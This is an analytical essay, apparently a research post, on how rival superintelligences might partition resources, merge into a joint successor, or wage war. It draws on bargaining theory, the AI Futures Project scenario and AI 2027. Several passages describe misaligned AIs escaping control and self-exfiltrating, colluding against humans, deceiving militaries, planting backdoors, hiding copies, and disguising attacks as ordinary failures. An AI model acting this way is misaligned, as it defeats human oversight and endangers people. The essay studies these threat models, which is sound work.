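Tomasik expects each side's share to match its chance of winning if the two kept fighting. That chance depends partly on future growth, so a weaker side that expects to catch up will hold out for more than its present strength would earn. For the same reason, the founders of a growing company may refuse an early offer to buy it.

The bargaining range contains many possible deals, and the Nash bargaining solution is one way to choose among them. Suppose B has a 40% chance of winning a war and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so peace saves 0.2. If both are risk-neutral, they split that saving equally, and B gets 0.4, the same as its chance of winning.

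If A cares more about destruction and would lose 0.3 by fighting, B's share rises to 0.5. In general, B gets its chance of winning plus half the difference between A's loss and B's. B's share also rises if A is risk-averse. If war destroys nothing but A's utility is the square root of its share, the Nash solution gives a risk-neutral B about 52%, although B would win a war only 40% of the time.

### The AI Futures Project scenario

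The AI Futures Project's scenario of early 2026 describes a partition in detail. The scenario starts in early 2027, when OpenBrain is a month ahead of two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The top Chinese company, DeepCent, builds its model, Deep-1, from one it stole from OpenBrain.

A NeuroMorph model removes a rarely used safety check from hospital software, and four patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph then more than doubles the share of its computing power that it uses for safety. Elaris uses the resulting research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned. It expects its makers to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with Deep-1, which is also misaligned. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes the much stronger Deep-2.

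After someone leaks evidence against Agent-4, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph, gets most of OpenBrain's computing power. But Agent-4 has already escaped. It publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, India and Brazil, and some put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles.

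In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but avoids escalating further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a wider war that would weaken humanity's defenses. They contact Elara-3 and propose a deal instead. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the other 25% for the United States and its allies. The misaligned systems have little interest in Earth, so humans keep it.

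### Holding the deal together

The United States has far more computing power, so Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to ignore the agreement. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could also develop a decisive weapon, though this is less likely. The three systems therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. The idea comes from the joint successor in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

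Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the systems want new chips that can run only Consensus-1. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train AI on those chips. Inspectors can check both measures by looking. The shutdown is expensive, but it stops either side from racing ahead while the deal is still fragile.

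Intelligence agencies also try to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. Even 5% would be half as much as the 10% still running legally, and the owners of the hidden hardware could leave its cables in place. In the following months, the cable cuts give way to tamper-resistant devices that show what a server is doing. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI development.

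### Why the weaker side gets three quarters

Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%. A rough calculation shows how averse Elara-3 must be to risk and to deaths in a war to accept a quarter of space anyway.

Suppose Elara-3 has a 90% chance of winning a war and its utility is the square root of its share of space. A guaranteed quarter is worth 0.5 to it, and a 90% chance of everything is worth 0.9. It should accept the quarter only if the war's destruction would reduce its utility by at least 0.4, which is 40% of the value of owning all of space. A war with biological weapons might be that bad for a system that serves the people on Earth. Risk aversion alone would be enough only if a quarter of space were worth at least 90% as much as the whole. Some people might feel that way, since it is hard to imagine how they would use the other three quarters.

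Even then, the deal is poor for Elara-3. If it would lose exactly 0.4 in a war, and war is worth 0.1 to the misaligned pair, the Nash bargaining solution gives the pair about 45%. The scenario gives them 75%, and with it the whole gain from avoiding war, as if they could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Readers raised other doubts in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove how dangerous they are, even though they have been hiding their weapons. The same reader asked why other countries would trust a treaty in which the United States gives up its advantage for no visible reason. Another expected countries to attack chip factories.

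Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found its pace a bit too fast and its ending a bit too optimistic, though similar events often occur in the war games the group runs. Kokotajlo thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The scenario's author considers it plausible that the deal would collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The plot also requires that people invested early in ways to verify how chips are used, and that there is an aligned system to negotiate with. The author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

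Without Elara-3, the split would probably be different, because two misaligned systems that care little about Earth and don't mind risk would have no reason to give up extra resources for peace. The 2:1 split between Deep-2 and Agent-4 is a better guide to that case. Deep-2 gets more because it has more computing power and because the Chinese leadership, which trusts it, is much more powerful than any government that hosts Agent-4.

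### When one side grows faster

A division that matches the balance of power today may not match it later. Suppose A has 60% of all industry and doubles it every 12 months, while B has 40% and doubles it every 10. B catches up after about 35 months and has 60% itself less than six years after the division. If the odds of winning a war follow industrial strength, B can then demand new terms, and A, knowing this in advance, has a motive to attack early.

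Space could make such reversals more likely. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant suggests that an actor far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by building the first Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors around the sun. A Forethought podcast episode discusses the advantages of industrializing the solar system first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn by trial and error, and material that nobody has to launch from Earth. Rivals would therefore need to divide future opportunities for growth as well as what already exists.

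The danger may be temporary. Forethought argues that a civilization that has invented every major technology would no longer face upheavals from new ones. Once both systems have those technologies and have claimed everything they can reach, neither has much room to outgrow the other.

### The price of armed peace

If the two systems can't build a trusted enforcer like Consensus-1, each has to guard its own share. A simple model shows how expensive this can be. A and B each have 1 unit of resources. A spends g on arms and B spends h, and they use the rest to produce things. Suppose everything they produce is open to seizure, and each side ends up with a share equal to its share of the arms. A then gets

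g / (g + h) × (2 − g − h).

If B spends 0.5 on arms, A's best choice is also 0.5. That gives A 0.5, while spending 0.4 or 0.6 would give it about 0.49. The same is true for B, so both waste half of their resources, when each could have kept 1 without arms.

An agreement to disarm is hard to maintain because a small arsenal is very valuable against a nearly unarmed rival. If both sides spend 0.05 on arms, each gets 0.95. But if A secretly spends 0.1 instead, it gets 1.23. Deep cuts therefore require very reliable inspection.

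Good defences reduce what each side wastes on arms. Suppose each side can protect a fraction k of what it produces, and the two compete only over the rest. In equilibrium, each spends (1 − k)/2 of its resources on arms.

| Output that a rival can't seize | Spent on arms | Left for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.995 |

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything and leave a single winner with no need for arms. An even chance of winning that war is worth 0.8 to each side. Armed peace is worth more only if k is above 60%. Below that, two risk-neutral rivals that can't agree to disarm would both prefer to fight.

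### Attack and defence in space

Forethought argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The first allocation would then matter enormously, whether it came from a race to claim territory, an auction or a negotiated plan.

The physical argument that defenders have the advantage rests on distance. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away. An attacker there sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit a star or planet, because their orbits are predictable, but not a habitat that changes course at random. A projectile can adjust its aim on the way, but at 90% of the speed of light it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and a defender that spots it only has to push it slightly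 off course. An invasion fleet has to brake, which makes it easy to see.

To stay safe this way, a defender has to spread out and keep moving, which slows its computing because a computer works fastest when its parts are close together. The defender's advantage also shrinks as the two sides get closer. Between stars ten light-years apart, an attacker's aim is out of date by 20 years instead of 5 million, and between Earth and Mars by less than an hour. Two new superintelligences would start on the same planet, where distance hardly protects them.

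Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space near Earth today. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects favour attackers and make conflict more likely. Goodman recommends countering this with defensive technology and doctrine and more sharing of information. An article in The Space Review argues instead that defence is the stronger form of warfare in space as well, drawing on the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz. Both works are about US military strategy, so neither settles what superintelligences could do, but conflict near Earth is closer to the first years of a partition than a war between galaxies would be.

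There might be no defence against some dangers. JordanStone (2025) worries in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* about self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. With many independent actors and enough time, somebody would almost inevitably start such a disaster unless a very effective government prevented it. Even with only two actors, if each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting one every thousand years, the chance of a disaster over a billion years would be about 86%. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, and an advanced civilization might be able to contain self-replicating machines.

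The philosopher Phil Torres also expects space settlement to lead to conflict between colonies that no common authority can restrain. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this view largely flawed and unpersuasive.

### Goals that want different things

Two sides give up the least in a partition when they want different things. Suppose A values the solar system at 80 and the rest of space at 20, while B values them at 1 and 99. If they split both regions evenly, each side gets 50. If A takes the solar system and B takes everything else, A gets 80 and B gets 99.

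Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists differences that would allow such trades even between very advanced parties. One side may want rocky planets, while the other may not care what kind of matter it gets. One may want resources soon, while the other can wait. One may also be more willing to accept a distant galaxy that aliens might already occupy. Sometimes the same resources can serve both goals, so the two sides don't need to divide them.

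Forethought expects much smaller gains when both sides value resources in proportion to their amount and don't discount the future. If one system wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as many staples as possible, both need matter, and every ton that one uses is lost to the other. Misaligned superintelligences are usually pictured this way, so having very different goals may not be enough for two of them to divide the world with little loss to either.

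Different goals also create opportunities for extortion. If A cares intensely about something that B can damage with little loss to itself, B can threaten it and demand a larger share. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would lose little by giving up Earth, but that also makes it easy for them to threaten it.

Even the 80–99 trade may not be safe for B. A would control the solar system and all existing industry. B would own the rest of space in name only until its probes had left and built factories. Before accepting, B would need some way to stop A from shooting down the probes.

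## Merging into a single joint agent

In a full value handshake, two superintelligences would design a joint successor, hand it everything they own and shut down. Unlike in a partition, neither would be left to break the deal later.

### From a mailing list to the value handshake

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list on superintelligence, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and each may keep secrets from the other. A merger avoids some of these difficulties, but it creates a bigger company whose managers and staff may serve themselves rather than the owners. Dai thought AI systems could avoid both kinds of problem by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and assets.

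This would also make inspection easier than it is for programs that read each other's code, because the two AIs only have to check the new machine while they build it together, and neither has to prove which code it is really running.

Later forum discussions named this "secure joint construction" and added a safeguard so that neither AI would lose by handing over its resources first. The two AIs, A and B, could program the successor to act as A would if B withholds its resources, to act as B would if A withholds its own, and to carry out the compromise only if both hand theirs over.

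The best-known version comes from a blog post that Scott Alexander published on April Fool's Day 2018. In it, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. If both know that the paperclip AI would win a war with 60% probability, they can rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. According to Issawiki's commentary on the post, *The Hour I First Believed*, this merger is one of five ideas in a larger argument about cooperation between universes. The argument assumes that one superintelligence gains complete control of each universe, which Issawiki disputes. Two systems that emerge on one planet within weeks of each other would have to attempt the merger much earlier, before either was secure.

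### What a merger saves

A joint successor has no rival to arm against. In the earlier model, if each rival could otherwise seize half of the other's output, a merger would leave a third more for each goal than armed peace would.

A joint agent can also put every resource to its best use. Suppose a ton of one kind of asteroid makes three paperclips or one staple, and a ton of another kind makes one paperclip or three staples. If A and B each own a ton of both kinds and don't trade, A makes four paperclips and B makes four staples. A joint agent with all four tons would make six of each. A partition could achieve this too, but the two sides would have to renegotiate whenever they discovered another resource that suited one side's goal better than the other's.

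The largest benefit of merging may be that it removes the motive for preventive war. In the two-period example, a joint successor could spend 90% of the resources on A's goal in both periods. Both sides would do better than in a war, and B would no longer exist to demand better terms once it became strong.

### Why weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may not give a 60–40 split

It seems natural to weight each side's goal by its chance of winning a war. Suppose both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, and let x be the share that the successor spends on A's goal. The successor then maximizes

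0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This is largest when x = 1. Each ton spent on A's goal counts for 0.6 and each ton spent on B's for 0.4, so the successor spends everything on A's goal, which leaves B worse off than if it had fought.

The result changes if each side values extra resources less the more it already has. With logarithmic utilities, the successor maximizes

0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x).

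Moving slightly more resources to A's goal gains 0.6/x and loses 0.4/(1 − x) per unit. The gain and loss are equal when x = 0.6, so the successor gives 60% of the resources to A's goal and 40% to B's.

| Utility of a share x | A's share with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Weight on A's goal needed for a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 0.5, plus a rule for breaking ties |
| √x | 69% | 0.55 |
| ln x | 60% | 0.6 |

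Alexander's 60–40 mix therefore follows from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 only in the logarithmic case. In that case, both sides would accept any guaranteed share, however small, rather than risk ending up with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A's 60% chance of winning a war would then be no particular reason to give it a weight of 0.6. The risk-averse systems that Forethought proposes would be closer to the lower rows of the table, but misaligned superintelligences are usually pictured as belonging in the top row.

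The weights also mean nothing until the two sides agree on a scale for their utilities. If A multiplies all its utilities by ten, its own choices stay the same, but its goal counts ten times as much in the sum.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the Nash solution

The reason to use a weighted sum despite these problems is a theorem by Harsanyi. If A, B and the successor all maximize expected utility using the same probabilities, and the successor follows any preference that A and B share, then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

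Suppose instead that A and B value resources in proportion to their amount, but build a successor that maximizes 0.6 times the logarithm of the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of staples. It splits its resources 60–40, as they wanted. Then it gets the chance to take a gamble that is equally likely to double its resources or destroy 60% of them. The gamble increases resources by a fifth on average, so A and B would both have taken it. The successor refuses, because doubling a quantity raises its logarithm by less than losing 60% lowers it.

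Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. The Nash bargaining solution does select an outcome, and rescaling either side's utilities doesn't change it. In the earlier example, war carries a 0.2 chance of mutual ruin and is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. The Nash solution splits the 0.2 that peace saves equally, so A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42.

No unequal weights can produce a 58–42 split, because with proportional goals the successor would give everything to the side with the higher weight. With equal weights, all splits score the same, so the designers have to add a rule that selects 58–42, and A's greater strength is reflected in that rule rather than in the weights. The arrangement is also fragile, because if paperclips turn out to take 1% fewer resources to make than staples, the tie disappears and the successor makes only paperclips. These problems don't arise with square-root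 utilities and a war that destroys nothing. The Nash solution then gives A about 61%, and weights of about 0.56 and 0.44 produce that split.

A and B could also choose the successor by lottery, building a pure paperclip maximizer with probability 0.58 and a pure staple maximizer with probability 0.42. Agents with proportional goals value this lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed 58–42 split.

For some pairs of goals, a lottery is the only way to make a merger acceptable to both AIs. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives an example in which one AI needs at least 60% of the universe as paperclips, another needs at least 60% as staples, and neither values a smaller share. A successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. If the AIs know in advance which goal that is, the AI with the other goal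 refuses to merge. Both might accept a successor that tosses a coin, but an expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to the better option. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the resulting AI is irrational by the standard theory.

They can avoid this by tossing the coin before they build the successor. But the successor then has only one of the two goals, and the loser has a reason to back out before the handover.

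### When the two sides predict different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities. Two separately trained systems may not have them, and averaging their beliefs can make merging worse for both than staying separate. Dai imagines two AIs that find an alien safe whose contents are worth 3 units to either of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so on its own it expects 2.7 units from trying its guess. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 units from a try and doesn't make one. The two AIs foresee this and decide not to merge.

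Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient joint agent does instead. It judges how well an action serves each side by that side's own beliefs. It also changes the priority it gives each side as evidence comes in. After any series of observations, a side's priority is proportional to

starting weight × probability that the side gave to those observations.

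In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's interests can't match this for both of them. The better agreement is in effect a bet on the color, and Critch proves that an efficient joint agent settles every such bet that both sides would want to make. *Servant of Many Masters*, a paper from later in 2017, covers the same result.

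The shift can be drastic. Suppose A starts with a priority of 60%, and every day the successor observes something that B had given a 60% chance and A only 50%. A's priority falls to about 46% after three days, 20% after ten and less than 1% after thirty. A agreed to this because it expected to win the bets. With proportional goals, the change is even more abrupt, because the successor switches all its effort to B's goal as soon as B has the higher priority.

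So a merger between systems with different views of the world may end up serving only one of them. But the result assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. If A and B pool their evidence before they merge, they should disagree less, and the priorities should move less. Critch lists other problems that the theorem leaves open. A side might give up some priority in return for the other's information. Either side might lie about its beliefs or exaggerate what it could get without a deal. And an efficient policy may still leave one side worse off than it would be without a deal, since a policy that ignores B can be efficient.

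### Consensus-1 and replacement in stages

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a merger between two misaligned systems. OpenBrain's Agent-5 is far beyond human ability by mid-2028. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both get control of new factories and arms.

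In 2029, the two systems propose a peace treaty under which America and China will both replace their AI with Consensus-1. The two systems jointly design Consensus-1 and the chips it runs on. It combines its designers' distorted goals, although its official goal is for both countries to flourish.

The replacement happens in stages, and both sides monitor it. If one side defects when the process is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own hardware that already runs the new AI, Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's hardware. Either side can hide data centers, but Consensus-1 will search for them once it runs on most of that side's hardware.

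A simple model shows how this protects the deal. Suppose A has 60% of all hardware and B has 40%. Both replace their hardware at the same rate, and each side's chance of winning equals the share of hardware that fights for it. The last column covers a different kind of cheating, where A has hidden a flaw in the successor that makes it obey A.

| Hardware replaced | A's chance if A defects openly | B's chance if B defects openly | A's chance if it secretly controls the successor |
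|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 42% | 28% | 72% |
| 60% | 24% | 16% | 84% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 96% |

Open defection becomes less attractive with each chip replaced. But the procedure gives no protection before the first chip is replaced, so a side that would gain by striking first still has that motive while the two are designing the successor. The procedure also makes a hidden flaw in the successor more valuable to the side that planted it. If A planted the flaw, B keeps handing hardware to a machine that A controls.

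AI 2027 treats designing the successor as the easy part, because developers who can make a superintelligence follow a written specification can also make it follow a treaty. This makes possible a second version of Consensus-1, which enforces an agreement instead of blending goals. The AI Futures Project used that version in its 2026 scenario, where Consensus-1 enforces the 50/25/25 division of space.

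The 2025 story doesn't explain how the blend turns out. Its main text describes the Earth of 2035 as Agent-4's version of utopia (Agent-5 was built to serve Agent-4) and doesn't mention how far DeepCent-2's goals were met.

### Doubts about the merger

In a 2025 response to AI 2027, Gatlen accepts that the two systems would have good reasons to merge but doubts that they could. If Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, the weaker system can't tell whether the stronger one is deceiving it about the joint agent's design. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognize a bad car won't pay the price of a good one.

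How much this matters depends on what war is worth to the weaker side. In the example where war is worth 0.32 to B and the Nash solution gives it 0.42, B should merge only if it is more than 76% sure that the successor is honest (0.32 / 0.42). In the earlier example where A would win 95% of the wars that don't ruin both sides, war is worth only 0.04 to B and the Nash solution gives it 0.14, so 29% confidence is enough. Although a much weaker system is easier to fool, it also has less to lose by merging.

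The leader has to be more careful. In that second case, war is worth 0.76 to A and the merger 0.86. If a badly designed successor would be worth nothing to A, then A must be at least 88% sure that the design works to prefer the merger to war, even if nobody cheats.

That kind of confidence may be hard to get, because a neural network's goals are entangled with everything else it has learned. Gatlen estimates a roughly 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with 99% accuracy, though this figure is an intuition and Gatlen admits to limited knowledge of verifiable contracts. Transferring values is a problem even before a rival is involved. Agent-4 has about a month to make Agent-5 loyal to it, and Gatlen gives it a 7% chance of succeeding and a 21% chance of believing that it has.

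In the story, Agent-4 avoids most of this work by giving Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, without settling what its own real values are. Two rivals could do something similar by building a successor that keeps both of them running and supplies each with an agreed share of resources. This would be more like a policed partition than a merger and would lose some of the savings, but nobody would have to extract any values.

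Gatlen's last objection is that a merger might take too long. Negotiation, design and checking could give human overseers time to become suspicious or somebody else time to build a stronger model. In AI 2027, more than a year passes between the first understanding and the replacement of the chips. In the earlier example of a leader that has just hit a ceiling on growth, a binding deal is too late after about 15 days. A merger on the AI 2027 schedule therefore needs something else to keep the peace in the meantime, such as two governments that can both still switch their systems off.

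### A lottery over which system is deleted

Gatlen suggests that the two systems might prefer to draw lots for survival. Suppose a war would have a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control, and a 50% chance of destroying both. They could instead agree to a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5.

| Result | War | Lottery |
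|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent-2 takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% |

Both systems double their chances, and neither has to extract its values or design a mind. DeepCent-2 could ask for more, though, because the Nash solution would split the 50 percentage points saved by avoiding war equally and give it 35%. Any odds that give Agent-5 between 40% and 90% are better for both than war.

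Agents with proportional goals would value the lottery as much as a merger that splits everything 80–20, apart from the merger's gains in efficiency. Risk-averse agents would much rather merge. With square-root utilities, both would prefer any guaranteed split that gives Agent-5 between 64% and 96% of the resources to the lottery.

Gatlen points out that the lottery has its own enforcement problem. Each system needs proof that the loser and all its hidden copies have been deleted, and no stronger third party exists to carry out the deletion. A system that lets its rival delete it after a loss may also have given that rival the means to attack before the draw.

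Secure joint construction might help. The two systems could build a simple caretaker program together and hand it all their hardware. The caretaker would then draw the lot and pass everything to the winner. It wouldn't need to represent either system's values, so it should be far easier to check than Consensus-1. It would still have to be free of hidden flaws, and hidden copies of either system would remain a danger.

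### Systems without explicit utility functions

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which predicts that AI systems will cooperate far more easily than humans, for example by combining their utility functions. Readers objected that a neural network may have no explicit utility function, even if it behaves as if it maximizes one.

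Dai replied that two such systems could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. Humans might come closest to this by raising children together, but Dai expected it to be much easier and take fewer resources for AI systems. They might also isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then train a successor on a weighted average of the two evaluations, though they would still have to look inside the networks to set the weights. Dai expected systems whose evaluations were too tangled to separate to lose out to those that could merge. Dai also thought that a system might develop an explicit statement of its values as it improved itself, to protect against manipulation and gradual changes in its goals.

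These replies make a merger plausible in the long run but do less to answer Gatlen's objection about time. Competition can favor systems that merge easily only if there are many systems and enough time for some to lose. Neither condition holds when two systems emerge a few weeks apart. Another critic noted that the ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually, and that current AI systems can't merge at all.

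Bargaining over a successor also gives each side a reason to change or misstate its goals. If the Nash solution favors the side that minds war less, A could rewrite itself to mind war less before the inspection, and the inspectors would then confirm its claim that it does. Dai proposed basing the deal on each system's original goals, reconstructed from records of its training, but rivals from secretive companies may not have each other's records.

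Human control can also hinder a merger. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the joint agent would have to either accept human correction or resist it. Two misaligned systems might therefore have to escape their makers' control before they could merge.

### A singleton by another road

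Dai suggested in 2008 that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. How much such a singleton differs from one created by conquest depends on its goals. If it spends 42% of the universe on staples, B gets something it would not have got if A had won. If the two sides chose the successor by lottery, or if its priorities have shifted almost entirely to the goal of the side that predicted better, it serves one side's goal, much as if that side had won a war without damage.

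Some theorists prefer a joint agent that keeps its members' interests separate. Its parts might make decisions by a procedure such as "I cut, you choose", which protects each side even in situations that nobody foresaw during the negotiations. But parts that keep real power can use it against each other, so the agent could still break up, and A and B would again have to worry about who would win.

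Dai also considered minds that can't merge physically but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. Groups of them might keep combining as long as an outsider could check that everyone had made the change. When only two groups were left, there would be no outsider, and the process might stop. Two rival superintelligences would start in that position, so a merger would depend largely on whether they could build and check a successor together.

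## What a war between superintelligences would involve

If two superintelligences can't trust a partition and can't check a joint successor, they may fight.

### Why some people expect a war

The simplest argument for expecting war is that the systems' goals are incompatible. If one system aims to turn the universe into paperclips and another aims to turn it into pencils, they cannot both use the same matter. On this view, every such system is a mortal threat to every other, and they fight until all the survivors share one goal. Even a small difference is enough, such as a preference for metal paperclips over plastic ones. An old version of a system may even be the enemy of the new version that its developer is about to replace it with.

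On this view, the leader also has a reason to strike early. Suppose it has a 30% chance of taking over the world from humans today and would have a 50% chance in three weeks. By then it would also face an equally strong rival, which would halve its chance of ending up in control to 25%, so it does better to attack now.

The two could instead join forces against humanity first. If they had an 80% chance of success together, and each then had an even chance of beating the other, each would have a 40% chance of final victory. But either might betray the alliance. The table uses invented numbers for each side's chance of final victory, in percent, with A's first.

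| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| A attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a payoff of 20. The only third party strong enough to stop them would be another AI, which would want to get rid of them both.

The bargaining model is a strong objection to the first part of this argument. It already assumes that whatever one side gets, the other loses, and under it there are still deals that both sides prefer to war. The pencil maximizer could expect more pencils from a guaranteed half of the universe than from an even fight that might destroy both sides. The allies in the table could likewise split the universe instead of fighting a final battle for it.

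The argument about betrayal is harder to answer. In the table, attacking a partner that waits gains only one point, so a penalty of two points would make peace stable. But each side would still attack if it expected the other to. The case for war therefore depends on whether the rivals can make binding promises, reveal what they are hiding and avoid incompatible demands, not on how different their goals are.

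### Forms of fighting

The most direct way to weaken a rival is to disable the computers it runs on. Human armies have already begun to attack data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack knocked out two of the three zones in one of Amazon's cloud regions. Amazon described structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies normally rely on spare capacity at other sites, but *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

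Such an attack might do little to an AI system with copies on other continents. The American military also uses Amazon's cloud, but it is not known whether the strikes affected its work (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A superintelligence would probably also attack through software, which could reach many sites at once.

A second form of war is seizing industry. Bombing a chip factory would deny it to both sides, so a system might prefer to take over the factory's software or get its managers to obey. It would also need the staff, at least at first. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) notes that AI systems depend on people to maintain their hardware. Until robots can do this work, a system that wrecks the human economy may cause its own shutdown.

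The rivals could also fight through states and armies, as the misaligned systems do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. In that scenario, Agent-4 creates demand for its services by helping hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs. Governments that then use it for policing see crime fall sharply. Where governments don't give it control of their weapons, it secretly plants backdoors in their military software.

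An easier way for a superintelligence to use humans would be to tell them that its rival is misaligned and let them shut the rival down. The rival could do the same, so this works best for a system that its own makers trust or can no longer control.

### A quick strike or a long stalemate

A war could end before people knew it had started. The attacker would prepare in secret, disable its rival within hours and make the collapse look like an ordinary technical failure, so that nobody investigated the survivor. It would attack only if it were confident of finding every copy of its rival, because a copy that escaped could retaliate or warn humans.

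Hidden copies make that confidence hard to get. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of finding any given copy, and finding one doesn't affect its chance of finding another. It then has a 90% chance of finding all of them if there are 10, a 37% chance if there are 100 and almost no chance if there are 1,000. The copies protect each other much less if they share a weakness, as Amazon's backup sites did when they were all within range of the same drones. Similarly, a flaw in one program might let the attacker disable a thousand copies that all rely on it.

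A copy that survives also needs chips to be dangerous. The most advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, so the length of a war may depend on who can hold those factories. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of computing power, and each month fighting destroys a fifth of what each side has. A side that can make new chips replaces all its losses.

| Who can make new chips | After 6 months: A, B | After 12 months: A, B |
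|---|---|---|
| Only A | 100, 26 | 100, 7 |
| Both | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Neither | 26, 26 | 7, 7 |

If A captures the factories, B loses within about a year, even if A never finds B's last copy. If each side has its own factories, a stalemate can last indefinitely. If both can destroy factories but neither can protect them, the two systems weaken each other, and humans or a third AI may become strong enough to affect the outcome.

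A war is more likely to be short if attacks are easy to prepare and hard to stop, though it may destroy both sides if both have such weapons. Its length also depends on when it starts. A laggard that escaped its developer a week ago may have only a few copies, all running on someone else's hardware. Within months it could have thousands of copies and its own suppliers. If the leader is weeks ahead, its best chance of a quick victory therefore comes early, and a war that starts later is more likely to be long.

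### Harm to humans

A war could hurt people even if neither side aimed at them, because data centers, power stations and ports are close to cities. A misaligned system has no reason to limit the damage beyond what suits its own plans. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that competition between superintelligent systems could be very bad for at least some humans. It also suggested that such systems might cooperate to protect the people they serve, but this would not apply to two misaligned systems, which serve nobody.

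Many more people would suffer from losing systems they depend on. The damage to Amazon's three sites interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Kahn also reports that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, even a planned shutdown of most AI computing throws the economy into disarray, and some people fear a complete collapse. The planners tried to spare ordinary users, who needed only 13% of that computing power before the shutdown. Two systems at war would not try to spare them, and might also cut off the electricity that water supplies and hospitals need.

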